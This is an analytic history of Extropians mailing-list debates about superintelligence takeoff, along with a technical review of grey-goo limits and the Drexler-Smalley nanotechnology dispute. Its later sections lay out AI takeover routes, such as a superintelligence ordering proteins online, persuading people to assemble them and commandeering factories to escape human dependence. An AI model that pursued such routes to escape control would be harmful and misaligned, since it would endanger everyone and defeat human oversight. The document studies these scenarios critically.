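The engineer would make infinitely many improvements in less than eight and a half years. But if each redesign is 1 percent harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, so every redesign takes a month and the engineer's intelligence doubles about every six years. If each redesign is 2 percent harder, intelligence grows by a roughly constant amount per year. A small difference in how quickly the work gets harder can therefore determine whether the result is an explosion or ordinary progress.

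Hanson expected the work to get harder, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schooling adds less and less to their productivity. Average IQ scores rose steadily during the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but chip speeds had not begun to double more often. These examples show that rising difficulty is common, but they are weaker evidence about a machine that can rewrite its own mind, since none of the people in them could do that.

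Yudkowsky had argued for an explosion in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first posted in 1996. He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years and that computers equal to humans take over the research. Their first doubling would take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research would take one calendar year, and the following doublings would take six months, then three, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

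Hanson said this was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, and he tested it against history. If the speed of progress depended on the total amount of thinking in the world, computers should have improved faster as the population grew. The population had tripled since 1930, but doubling times had not shrunk to match. If progress depended instead on the amount of thinking about computer hardware, doubling the number of hardware researchers should halve the doubling time, and Hanson did not think anyone would expect that.

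Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only as an illustration of positive feedback. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought. His confidence also rested on his belief that he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Nobody gave him such a project, so the claim went untested, and his confidence in his own abilities is poor evidence about how fast a machine could improve.

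Finney suggested a less extreme mechanism. If computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's, and their combined power grew to thousands or millions of times that of humanity, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson thought this plausible but noted that, at the rates of the time, it implied a doubling perhaps every two years, which might be too slow for the sudden change Vinge described. That pace would still be very fast by the standards of any economy so far. Growth well short of Yudkowsky's infinite series can therefore still leave people little time to correct a machine's aims.

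Max More was sure that researchers would eventually build AI as intelligent as a human, but he doubted that this would quickly lead to anything much smarter. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not worked out how to make them smarter. He argued that an AI that only thought faster would have no better ideas about intelligence, and that a community of human researchers can already do a great deal of thinking by dividing up the work.

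More's other objection was that superintelligence would not bring immediate power over the physical world. Even a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with companies and people who moved at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence.

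More and Bostrom disagree most directly about that exception. If a superintelligence could develop assemblers quickly, it would soon escape most of the delays More described. If it first needed years of experiments with expensive equipment, it would depend on people during that time, and they might notice what it was doing. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford also thought that physical power would require dealing with the rest of humanity. Vinge replied that the new beings would soon have their own infrastructure, but did not explain how they would get it.

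Other contributors questioned whether one system would overpower everyone else. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, pointed out that nuclear weapons had not allowed the United States to stop other countries from building them. A technology would give its first owner unlimited power only if nobody could stop it or hide from it, and if the owner was far ahead, could detect every rival project, and was willing to risk desperate counterattacks. Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology were more likely to emerge among many prototypes and competing groups. This makes a takeover by a single machine less likely, but it is less reassuring if several of the competitors are machines indifferent to people.

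The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that a superintelligence would want to dominate humans. He argued that people and bacteria can both claim to be the Earth's dominant species because they mostly occupy different niches, and that machines might likewise want things that people do not use. Vinge agreed that this was possible, and suggested that the most powerful machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. Less powerful ones, he added, might remain on Earth with humans. Nielsen's argument offers little reassurance about machines that are indifferent to people, since they may still use the same energy and matter.

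### Vinge's ranking

On 15 September 1998 Vinge ranked the possible outcomes from most to least probable, while calling it "really foolish" to bet on them:

1. A very hard takeoff, with intelligence spread across a great many small, connected processors.
2. No Singularity, because programmers never get beyond conventional software engineering and cannot manage the complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which technology makes people themselves smarter, tied with "Metaman", in which people and machines gradually merge into something like a single organism.

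Vinge gave no percentages, so his ranking would look the same whether he thought a hard takeoff had a probability of 30 percent or 60 percent. The ranking also does not separate outcomes that people survive from those they do not. Elsewhere in the discussion, he wrote that a soft takeoff would be far safer and that he hoped for one. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race between two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. Both would take greater and greater risks as their spies reported on each other's progress.

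Vinge's two leading outcomes are opposites, and which one happens depends on whether software can keep up with hardware. He suggested watching how programmers design large systems. He would bet against the Singularity if they kept using deterministic methods, but thought it was probably coming if they began to use unpredictable, biological methods because these worked better for very complex systems. That shift would give some reason for worry, because people usually know less about the aims of a system they have grown than of one they have designed line by line.

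Hanson had hoped that Vinge would defend specific claims about when superintelligence would come and how fast things would then change. He gave up when Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress such intelligence produced would be harder to understand. Mitchell Porter, another contributor, then joked that he had settled the disputed questions by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. None of the participants had data that could have settled them.

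### Yudkowsky's first allegiance

Yudkowsky wrote in his 1998 comment that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He did not know whether superintelligences improved the species that created them or took those species apart for spare atoms. If he had to choose between people and the superintelligences, he would side with the superintelligences.

He wanted the Singularity to come soon, and his T-shirts had "Singularity 2005" on them, which he called a target date and not a prediction. He was in a hurry partly because he expected a dangerous period beforehand, when people would have nanotechnology and other new weapons but no superintelligence. That period might last a generation, and going straight to AI would avoid it. Bostrom later advised developing superintelligence before nanotechnology for a similar reason, but his advice does not require anyone to be indifferent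 to the machine's values.

Yudkowsky thought the machine should find the right values for itself. He could not work out the ultimate good, so he proposed to aim for greater intelligence, which would be better able to do so. He thought that superintelligent beings would also be more likely to be motivated by the good and better equipped to bring it about, and that if they exterminated humanity, their reasons would be so good that their victims, given the same intelligence, would agree with them. He admitted that his argument assumed that morality was a matter of truth, and wrote that if it was a product of human evolution, "I could be suicidally wrong".

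The argument works only if there are moral truths that a superintelligence could discover, and if discovering them would change what it does. Bostrom's bench-maker is a counterexample to the second claim. It could know everything about morality and keep making benches, because nothing in its design connects that knowledge to its choices. Yudkowsky said little about why intelligence would connect the two.

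He also made an engineering argument against imposing arbitrary goals, which he called a "hideously bad idea." A programmer might order an AI to serve humans, but as the machine changed, its concept of "humans" might come to include robots, or its concept of "serve" might change into something terrible. If the AI's goals instead depended entirely on reasoning, he claimed, a serious error would make them collapse and leave the machine inert. The worry about shifting concepts is sound and applies to any attempt to give a machine values. The claim that errors would make the machine harmless is much less convincing, because mistaken reasoning can still produce a definite instruction.

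Vinge felt drawn to Yudkowsky's comment and distrusted it for that reason. Yudkowsky was claiming that the Singularity was both good and almost inevitable, and Vinge remarked that many successful ideologies, true or not, had relied on this combination. Yudkowsky also said he would have put the chance of a Singularity at 5 percent when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. This early figure is a subjective probability that one experiment would produce a Singularity, not a catastrophe.

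Yudkowsky changed his mind about values sometime between that comment and 29 September 2000. By then he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and was writing about "Friendly AI" in *Eugene's nuclear threat* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He would trust any AI team that succeeded, provided it had shown a basic concern with making its machine friendly. Three days later he explained that before letting an AI develop without limit, he would want to see it give reasonable and friendly answers in cases its programmers had not specified, and stay friendly through at least one unaided change in its philosophy or mental design. If by then it was more altruistic than its programmers and understood altruism better than they did, he saw no reason to limit its development.

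This was a change from 1998, when he had been ready to accept whatever the machine decided. He still meant to give it the final decision, but only after checking its character. The check is sensible, but a machine that improves itself very rapidly might go through thousands of redesigns, and keeping its character intact through one does not show that it would do so through the rest.

### Joy, More and relinquishment

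In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for people to relinquish some of the most dangerous research. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Max More replied that people should embrace the future instead, though he ranked nanotechnology and runaway AI as greater dangers than genetic engineering. This ranking is compatible with doubting a sudden takeoff, because it shows only which danger is larger.

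Another response, *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, uses Drexler's distinction between predicting engineering and predicting science. Engineering forecasts are relatively safe because they apply known principles, but nobody can predict new science. Its author, who had worked in AI, argued that understanding intelligence would take new science, so nobody could say when AI would come, whereas building an exact copy of a person atom by atom would be an engineering problem. This is a good objection to confident dates for AI. It does not rule out producing intelligence by evolution, however, a method that appeals because nobody has to understand intelligence first.

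### Leitl's fear of evolved AI

The evolutionary method alarmed Eugene Leitl, a list member interested in molecular circuitry. In *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, part of a September 2000 list discussion, Leitl (2000) based his forecasts on the physical limits of computing and on the assumption that evolution would continue wherever things copied themselves imperfectly and competed for limited resources. He asked whether anyone worked for rabbits, and argued that people would likewise have nothing to offer a superhuman AI that it could not get for itself. He also thought the methods that made an AI powerful would automatically make it less friendly.

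Leitl wanted governments to regulate any program that used evolutionary algorithms to mutate machine instructions directly. The rules would also cover virtual machines such as the one in which Ray ran Tierra, and enforcement would become stricter as computers became more powerful. He would allow such research only on computers kept permanently offline in a secure building. Data could go in but never come out, and staff would destroy old hard drives on site with thermite. He would outlaw projects that ran such code on volunteers' home computers. He wanted similar controls on engineered diseases and on replicators able to survive in the open, and preferred that the laboratories be far from Earth.

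Leitl meant the quarantine to keep infectious code from spreading through the networks during research. He was concerned with programs that, unlike Tierra's organisms, could run on other machines. By reducing the number of places where something could go wrong, the quarantine would lower the chance of an accident in any given period and gain time. He did not claim that it would contain a superintelligence.

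Others expected selection to work in humanity's favour. Brian Atkins (2000), a director of the Singularity Institute, forwarded a message from Goertzel, who was then building an AI system called Webmind. Goertzel was not very worried that AI would turn evil by itself, because it would not develop among predators and prey and its success would depend on being useful to people. He was more concerned about what malicious people might do with it.

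An extract from Goertzel's forthcoming book, attached to the message, is less reassuring. In it, he imagined a community of compassionate Webminds that liked to help one another. A single selfish Webmind would have an advantage there, so people would introduce more selfish ones and the compassionate community would break up. The others could refuse to deal with selfish members if they recognised them, but the selfish ones would learn to fool them. Goertzel had run simulations in which compassion made a community more intelligent, but he said this did not make the compassion stable. He doubted that his Webminds would go to war, because they could rewrite themselves much faster than people can adapt. He also wrote that with so many unknowns, assigning probabilities to the outcomes would be "more intuitive than rational".

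Goertzel's example also shows a gap in Leitl's argument. Selection can favour friendliness, as it has in the breeding of dogs. Leitl needed to show that powerful AI would come from selection that rewarded exploiting people or merely appearing friendly, but he mostly assumed it.

### The nuclear proposal

Leitl ended his message by saying that if somebody was about to succeed in building a superhuman AI or a grey goo replicator too early, in defiance of a universal moratorium, he would "nuke him without a second thought". He confirmed that he meant it literally. Yudkowsky's reply began the thread "Eugene's nuclear threat".

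Yudkowsky asked whether Leitl was really sure he knew better than the people who had managed to write the AI. He believed that one group would create one mind, which would create the Singularity, and that no policy could change this. He argued that laws and votes make sense for decisions people face repeatedly, but that this would be a single engineering decision. In his view, the best available solution was to trust the engineer. He expected force and politics to reduce the chance of a good outcome.

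Hanson pointed out that a week earlier Yudkowsky had doubted that the Earthweb, an imagined network for pooling people's judgement, would be benevolent. Yudkowsky answered that both scientists and the Earthweb were benevolent most of the time. In another message that day he added that the first builders would need competence as well as benevolence, and that he was not especially confident they would have it. He still thought that coercion would make matters worse. The weakness in his position is that skill at making a machine intelligent may not imply skill at giving it good aims. For example, in 1998 Yudkowsky himself had offered to build a superintelligence and had not wanted to give it human values.

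Leitl defended the proposal by arguing that if he was wrong, some researchers would die, but if the researchers were wrong, the AI might kill everyone on planets across millions of light years. Yudkowsky replied on 1 October that only the Earth was at stake, because if one planet's mistake could wipe out so many others, another planet's mistake would already have reached Earth. His main objection was that Leitl was proposing deliberate murder, on a principle that would allow anyone to kill researchers whose work they feared. That principle would let people who distrusted uploading kill the uploaders, and let Yudkowsky kill Leitl for slowing down AI in favour of nanotechnology.

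Leitl answered that such a disaster might already be spreading towards the Earth so fast that nobody would see it coming. He accepted that errors would happen and said that failing to act was also a decision. He did not think his principle covered everything people feared, since most research, including genetically modified crops, could not end the world. This narrows the principle, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because people who are wrong about which research could end the world would apply the principle just as confidently. The comparison of a few deaths with billions also leaves out how likely the attackers are to be right.

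In the same message Leitl called runaway AI worse than grey goo, because a superintelligence could follow people to settlements away from Earth. He thought such settlements would protect people fairly well against grey goo and engineered diseases, which could not easily follow them. He wanted to get as many people as possible into the settlements and complained that society gave this little priority.

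Samantha Atkins, another list member, quotes a later message in which he said he thought there weren't many ways people could end humanity permanently with existing knowledge. A large asteroid that nobody had noticed or a nearby gamma-ray burst could do it, he said, but those dangers were natural. He did not say how probable he thought any of them were, but he told Brian Atkins that he did not expect the threat from AI to matter for two or three decades.

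Leitl agreed that relinquishment could not work for long. He wanted governments to use force to suppress only the most dangerous research, and only until humanity was less vulnerable. Samantha Atkins doubted that anyone could say when that would be. She thought suppression without public support would itself be dangerous, and preferred open research because it would make dangerous work easier to notice early. Leitl also proposed identifying brilliant but disturbed people and locking them up. Atkins objected that sane people make disastrous decisions too. That concern is more relevant to the runaway AI scenario, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

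### Finney's list

On 2 October Hal Finney set out what somebody would have to assume to get from an attempt at a "wild" self-enhancing AI, bred by evolutionary techniques, to the end of humanity:

1. The process works well enough to produce some kind of AI.
2. The AI does not hit a bottleneck while improving itself.
3. The superintelligent AI wants to wipe out humans.
4. It succeeds.
5. This is a bad thing.

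Finney thought there was room for doubt at every point. Decades of work had failed to produce anything near human intelligence. Even if researchers reached that level, the program might be so complicated that a mind of ordinary human ability could do little to improve it. A smarter mind would be more complicated still. If complexity grew faster than intelligence, each improvement would be harder to find than the last, and progress would gradually stop.

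J. R. Molloy replied that this made no sense, because a smarter brain is better at seeing how to improve itself. That is true, but it does not answer Finney, who was comparing how much the ability grows with how much harder the task becomes. Hanson's self-improving engineer presents the same problem. Molloy's better suggestion was to run experiments to see how such systems evolve. Ray's experiments were a start, but they had produced nothing that could redesign its own code.

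Finney called it a leap to assume that an evolved AI would want to wipe out humanity. He thought its makers might manage to make it friendly, or it might find people useful. This condition on his list is too strict, because Bostrom's bench-maker would kill people as a side effect, without wanting to. The AI would only have to want something incompatible with human survival and not care enough about people to stop, which is true of many more possible machines. People's usefulness would protect them only until the AI could build something that did their work better.

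Finney pointed out that the AI might not succeed, because it would start with physical handicaps, and history and evolution give many examples in which the more intelligent side did not win. Molloy agreed, and wrote that Stephen Hawking was only as menacing as his electric wheelchair could make him. That comparison suits a machine that nobody helps, but a superintelligence that people relied on for advice or allowed to run factories could do far more.

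Finney did not attach probabilities to his conditions. He wanted to show that Leitl would have to be extraordinarily sure of himself to bomb a laboratory based on so many uncertain steps. The list is very effective at showing this, since bombing would kill people for certain to prevent something that might never happen. It is less effective as a reason to do nothing, because a modest chance that all the conditions hold might be enough to justify quarantine rules, which would do much less harm than bombs.

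### Whether the end of humanity would be bad

Finney's last condition caused the longest argument. He distinguished grey goo from a curious, exploring and more conscious form of life that replaced humanity. He argued that people justify killing less intelligent creatures whenever they eat meat. From a sufficiently detached point of view, he wrote, the replacement of humans "may not be entirely evil", though he did not say that it should happen.

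Samantha Atkins answered that humans were already curious and exploring, and that a faster mind was no reason to discard older ones. She added that eating animals did not justify anything either, since some people thought it barbaric. She wanted technology to transform humanity, not end it, and asked what framework would let a person step outside humanity and call its destruction acceptable. Hanson replied that any framework would allow this if it valued things for something other than their human DNA.

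Hanson's answer shows that a person could prefer AIs to humans, but not that any particular AI would deserve that preference. The successors Finney described are conscious and curious, but the AI in the runaway scenario might be neither. A machine that filled the universe with park benches would be an intelligent successor, but it might have nothing that Finney valued.

Atkins then asked what benefit people would get from being replaced. Hanson compared it to the benefit they get from having children or helping foreigners and animals, which comes from liking and caring about them. Leitl objected on 5 October that children do not eat their parents, while AIs might. He argued that if AIs developed slowly, it would make sense for them to return people's kindness, but if they developed fast, people would be "just reabsorbable scaffold". He recommended caution until somebody knew which it would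 be.

Hanson wrote on 9 October that it was hard to argue against caution, and he also believed that AIs would grow slowly enough to learn to reciprocate. But slow growth would not guarantee kindness in return. It would give AIs a reason to cooperate during the long period in which they needed people, but that reason might disappear once they no longer did.

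## 2000 to 2026: whether an AI could build self-replicating nanotechnology

In the classic version of the scenario, an AI stops needing people by building self-replicating nanotechnology. Bostrom had assumed in 1998 that a superintelligence could do this quickly. The AI would first have to obtain one working replicator, which would then have to multiply. Physics gives fairly good estimates of how long the multiplying would take, but nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take to obtain the first replicator.

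### How fast replicators could multiply

Suppose that the first replicator has a mass of 10^−15 kg, about that of a bacterium, and that it and all its descendants copy themselves every 1,000 seconds. After *n* doublings the population has a mass of 10^−15 × 2^*n* kg. To reach 10^15 kg, roughly the mass of all the carbon in living things, 2^*n* must equal 10^30, so

*n* = 30 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 100.

A hundred doublings of 1,000 seconds each take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. After 50 doublings, nearly 14 hours in, the whole population still weighs only about a kilogram. The starting mass hardly matters, since a replicator a thousand times heavier would save only ten doublings. The result depends on the copying time and on whether anything stops the doubling.

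In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, looked for things that would stop "ecophagy", the consumption of the biosphere by replicators, usually called grey goo. He took a replication time of 1,000 seconds from Drexler, who had calculated it for a general manufacturing system. A machine that made only copies of itself could be simpler. Freitas guessed that it would need at least 70 million atoms and two arms, each performing a million operations a second. Placing the atoms one by one would take 35 seconds, and he settled on a minimum replication time of about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

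Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in two or three hours if nothing else limited them. Freitas then considered what would slow them down.

Distance and scarce elements would both slow replicators. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to spread around the world from one place but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places, so distance would slow an accidental release much more than a planned one. The published designs contained far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A designer who knew this would presumably use less sulphur.

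Waste heat is harder to avoid. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules, unless the designers made a special effort to save energy. Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would therefore give off about 10^6 watts per kilogram. The Earth can shed extra heat only by warming, because a warmer surface radiates more. In Freitas's simplified model, which ignores greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the surface at about 281 kelvin (8 °C). At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the Earth could radiate about 5 × 10^16 watts more than it receives from the Sun. The replicators would give off that much heat when their total mass reached 5 × 10^10 kg, or about 0.001 percent of the mass of all living things.

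If the replicators kept the temperature at 300 kelvin, each later doubling would have to take twice as long as the one before. The last would take about 10^7 seconds, and all of these doublings together would take about twice that, or roughly seven months. If the replicators warmed the Earth by only 4 °C, which Freitas thought was near the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements, the last doubling alone would take some 20 months.

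He also considered replicators that do not eat living things. Some might build themselves from gases in the air and others from rock, both using sunlight for energy.

| Case | What limits growth | Freitas's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators eat the biosphere and nothing slows them | Copying time of 100 seconds | About 2 hours |
| They eat the biosphere and keep the Earth at or below 300 kelvin | Waste heat | About 7 months |
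| They eat the biosphere and warm the Earth by about 4 °C | Waste heat | About 20 months |
| They live in the air | Carbon dioxide, then sunlight | 2 days to block the Sun, and 72 more to use up the carbon in the air |
| They live on rock | Sunlight | About 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things |

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect all of these cases early enough to mount a defence. He recommended constant infrared surveillance from satellites, a long-term research programme on countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on artificial life in non-biological hardware, though software simulations could continue. He also thought replicators able to eat the biosphere would be so hard to design that they were highly unlikely to arise by accident.

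### Whether a warning would be enough

Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the numbers but disagreed with the conclusion. He called the 20-month case absurd because it assumed that replicators would eat the biosphere slowly to avoid notice, when people would notice the loss of New York regardless of any temperature readings. The seven-month case made more sense to him, but it depended on an energy figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Plants need only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would fall to about three weeks.

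Finney was right that the result is this sensitive, because the time is proportional to the energy released per kilogram. But he overstated the speed when he added that Drexler's best design would finish in minutes. He took that from Freitas's figure of 76 seconds, which assumes a copying time of one second and ignores heat. With 0.1 megajoules released per kilogram and a limit of 300 kelvin, Freitas's method gives about six hours, which is still much too short for anyone to design a defence.

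He also complained that Freitas had treated detection as the hard part. Freitas said defenders would have three advantages: they could prepare in advance, they would not have to replicate while fighting, and destroying a machine takes less effort than building one. But one defence he described would use about 10^21 microscopic robots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney pointed out that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while Freitas's attackers could not match the energy efficiency of a plant. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle later acknowledged that countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

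The airborne case is even worse. If replicators had already spread evenly through the atmosphere, only three and a half hours would pass between a 1 percent dimming of the Sun and complete darkness. Freitas thought that sensitive dust monitors could give a much earlier warning. He proposed a defensive fleet of robots that would sweep the air with a fine net. They would launch from a million sites, each holding 88 kg of robots. One sweep of the atmosphere would take a day, so the fleet would have to exist before the attack and launch at the first sign of it.

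Freitas assumed that attackers and defenders would have comparable technology, but if a superintelligence developed nanotechnology first, the defenders would have none. An AI also would not have to consume the biosphere to stop depending on people. A million tonnes of machinery might give it all the industry it needed, about one-fiftieth of the mass at which waste heat begins to matter in the seven-month case. The limits Freitas found are therefore a serious obstacle to the most extreme form of grey goo, but a much smaller one to an AI that uses replicators for something else. These limits are relevant only if somebody can build the replicator.

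### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules known as fullerenes, said that nobody could build self-replicating nanotechnology. Reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into the field, and he accepted part of Drexler's picture. In a passage quoted by a list member in *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, he agreed that mechanical assembly would almost certainly work at scales above one nanometre, but he doubted that it would work within the cubic nanometre where the chemical reaction happens.

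In September 2001 Smalley set out these doubts for a general audience in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Finney copied the main passages to the Extropians list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. A chemical bond depends on the exact position of all the atoms nearby, so a robot adding one atom must control the others as well. Smalley reasoned that it would need a separate arm for each, and that because the arms are also made of atoms, they could not all fit in a space one nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would cling to the arm carrying it and often could not be released in the right place. He wrote that both problems were fundamental and that self-replicating mechanical nanorobots were therefore impossible.

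Drexler replied in an open letter, and Baum (2003) introduced the full exchange of four letters in *Nanotechnology*. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. Since 1981 he had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom.

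The fingers argument, as Smalley first stated it, fails because ribosomes could not work either if a reaction required separate control of each atom. Smalley soon stopped defending it. He replied that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, then asked what Drexler's machines would use instead.

If the machine used something like an enzyme, Smalley continued, it would need water. It then couldn't make anything that is unstable in water, and living things cannot make crystals of silicon, steel, copper or most of the other materials of modern technology. If the machine worked without water, it would depend on a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to discover for centuries. He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

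Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Computers would control small conveyors and positioning devices, which would bring molecules together in a chosen place and orientation. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react with whatever they meet. Holding them in position would prevent most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never touch. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could do some of what water does around an enzyme. He calculated that, for suitable molecules, each device could carry out about a million reactions a second with very few errors. If one reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose a different reaction or a different product.

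Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would make them react, but said that it would mostly be the wrong reaction. During a reaction, many atoms have to move in a coordinated way, but a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement. An enzyme guides the reacting molecules by surrounding them with a large, carefully shaped group of atoms. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work without such guidance.

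The ribosome partly supports both men. It makes every protein in every living thing by repeating essentially one reaction, so a short list of reactions can yield an enormous variety of products, but those products are all proteins. To build diamond or silicon, Drexler needs reactions that work reliably on those materials, and a list that suits one material may be useless for another. Neither man reported an experiment that could determine how long the list is. Drexler said his calculations had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but this meant only that nobody had refuted them.

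Smalley's objection also doesn't apply to water-based machines, which he accepted could do precise chemistry and copy themselves, as bacteria do. Even if his objection is correct, an AI that could design organisms from scratch would have self-replicating machinery, although this machinery would be softer, slower and more vulnerable than the kind Drexler proposed.

### Factories instead of free-living replicators

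In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix explained in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* why manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) gave simplicity and efficiency as the reasons, and complained that fear of runaway replicators had distracted people from more serious matters, such as strategic competition between countries.

The desktop factory from his letters to Smalley illustrates the reasoning. Small devices inside it join molecules into parts, and larger devices join the parts into products, which may include another factory, so production can still double repeatedly. But the factory stays in one place and depends on somebody to supply purified chemicals, electricity and instructions. A free-living replicator would have to find and break down its own raw materials, power itself, and carry all its machinery and instructions with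 it. These abilities are difficult to design and add nothing to the factory's output, so a manufacturer has no reason to pay for them.

A factory cut off from its supplies would stop. But a superintelligence in control of the factories could supply the instructions itself and have them make more factories or the free-living replicators that no manufacturer would want.

Two years later, at the request of the United States Congress, a National Research Council committee published *A Matter of Size* (2006), an independent assessment of whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way of manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules move at random until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when they form ice. The committee found this feasible for materials and for simple devices such as medical sensors, which companies were already making.

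Errors become the main difficulty as products get more complicated. Simple self-assembly has no way to correct them, so each added part makes failure more likely. If one part in 10,000 goes wrong, a product with 10,000 parts comes out perfect about 37 percent of the time, but one with 100,000 parts comes out perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts. Living cells and ordinary factories avoid this by checking and sorting parts at each stage.

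The committee also considered machines of Drexler's kind, which it compared to very small scanning probe microscopes or to engineered ribosomes. To make large objects, such machines would have to combine a very low error rate, very high speed and nearly perfect energy efficiency. Proponents had given technical arguments that this was attainable. The committee concluded that no one could yet predict confidently from theory what such systems would achieve, and recommended supporting researchers who could provide experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, welcomed the recommendation in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

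The committee rejected Smalley's claim that this could never be done, but did not accept Drexler's calculations as proof that it could. That seems a fair reading of the evidence in 2006, when a few laboratories could place single atoms but none could manufacture anything that way.

### The protein route

Drexler had told Smalley that the development of nanofactories would probably begin in water. Engineers would use self-assembly to make simple molecular machines, use those machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to build better machines. He expected this to take a coordinated engineering effort in several stages.

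Yudkowsky later described an AI following the same path. In his version, a superintelligence with internet access designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories, and pays or persuades someone to combine them. The proteins form a crude first factory, which builds stronger machinery that doesn't need proteins or water. In a passage that appears in *Grey goo is unlikely*, the final product is "diamondoid bacteria", which replicate using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. These closely resemble the airborne replicators Freitas had analysed. Yudkowsky presents the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might think of something better.

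The route avoids some of Smalley's objections, because proteins do work in water and people can already order them. The difficult part is the change from proteins to diamond-like machinery, because the first factory must use tools made of soft, flexible molecules to carry out the reactions whose reliability Smalley questioned. The National Research Council offered some encouragement by noting that some enzymes work at high temperatures and pressures, and that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment, but neither example shows a protein building diamond.

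The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) identifies the underlying technology as diamond mechanosynthesis, which builds diamond structures through mechanically positioned reactions. After consulting Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about the experiments, titotal judged that the field was very far from producing any such machine. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" was also new; titotal traces it to a tweet of September 2021 and suggests that Yudkowsky coined it to make nanorobots seem more vivid.

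titotal also examined how far machine learning might speed the work up, and doubted that even a very capable AI could invent the technology in a short time. Critics replied that the present state of human research says little about what a superintelligence could do. titotal answered in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that the post concerned one proposed method and was never meant to refute AI risk as a whole.

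Slow progress by a small field is good evidence that a problem has no solution easy enough for a competent researcher to have found by now, but weak evidence that the problem is hard for every possible mind. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a superintelligence being clever enough to do without most of the experiments, not just cleverer than human researchers.

### The present state of the technology

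AI has helped most with the first stage of the protein route. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Programs can now predict the shape of many proteins from their chains, and other programs can propose new chains that should fold into a desired shape. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures. Researchers have designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, assemble into hollow cages, or speed up certain reactions. They still have to make and test their designs, because many that look good on a computer fail in the laboratory.

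Atomically precise fabrication has moved more slowly. By 2004 scientists associated with an Australian quantum computing project had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, and researchers have since used the method to make experimental quantum devices. A scanning probe opens each site by removing hydrogen atoms from a specially prepared flat surface. The National Research Council calculated that if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. This was an extrapolation, not a forecast, and it concerned patterns on a surface, which are much simpler than a machine with moving parts.

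No laboratory is known to have built a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory that can copy itself. The proteins designed in the 2020s are useful molecules, but a programmable factory would need many of them to work together, along with controls, a supply of parts and a way to correct errors.

### What intelligence could speed up

A superintelligence could shorten the design work. It could read the whole literature, compare far more designs than a human team, and identify the most informative experiments. It could also write the software for laboratory robots and raise the money for them.

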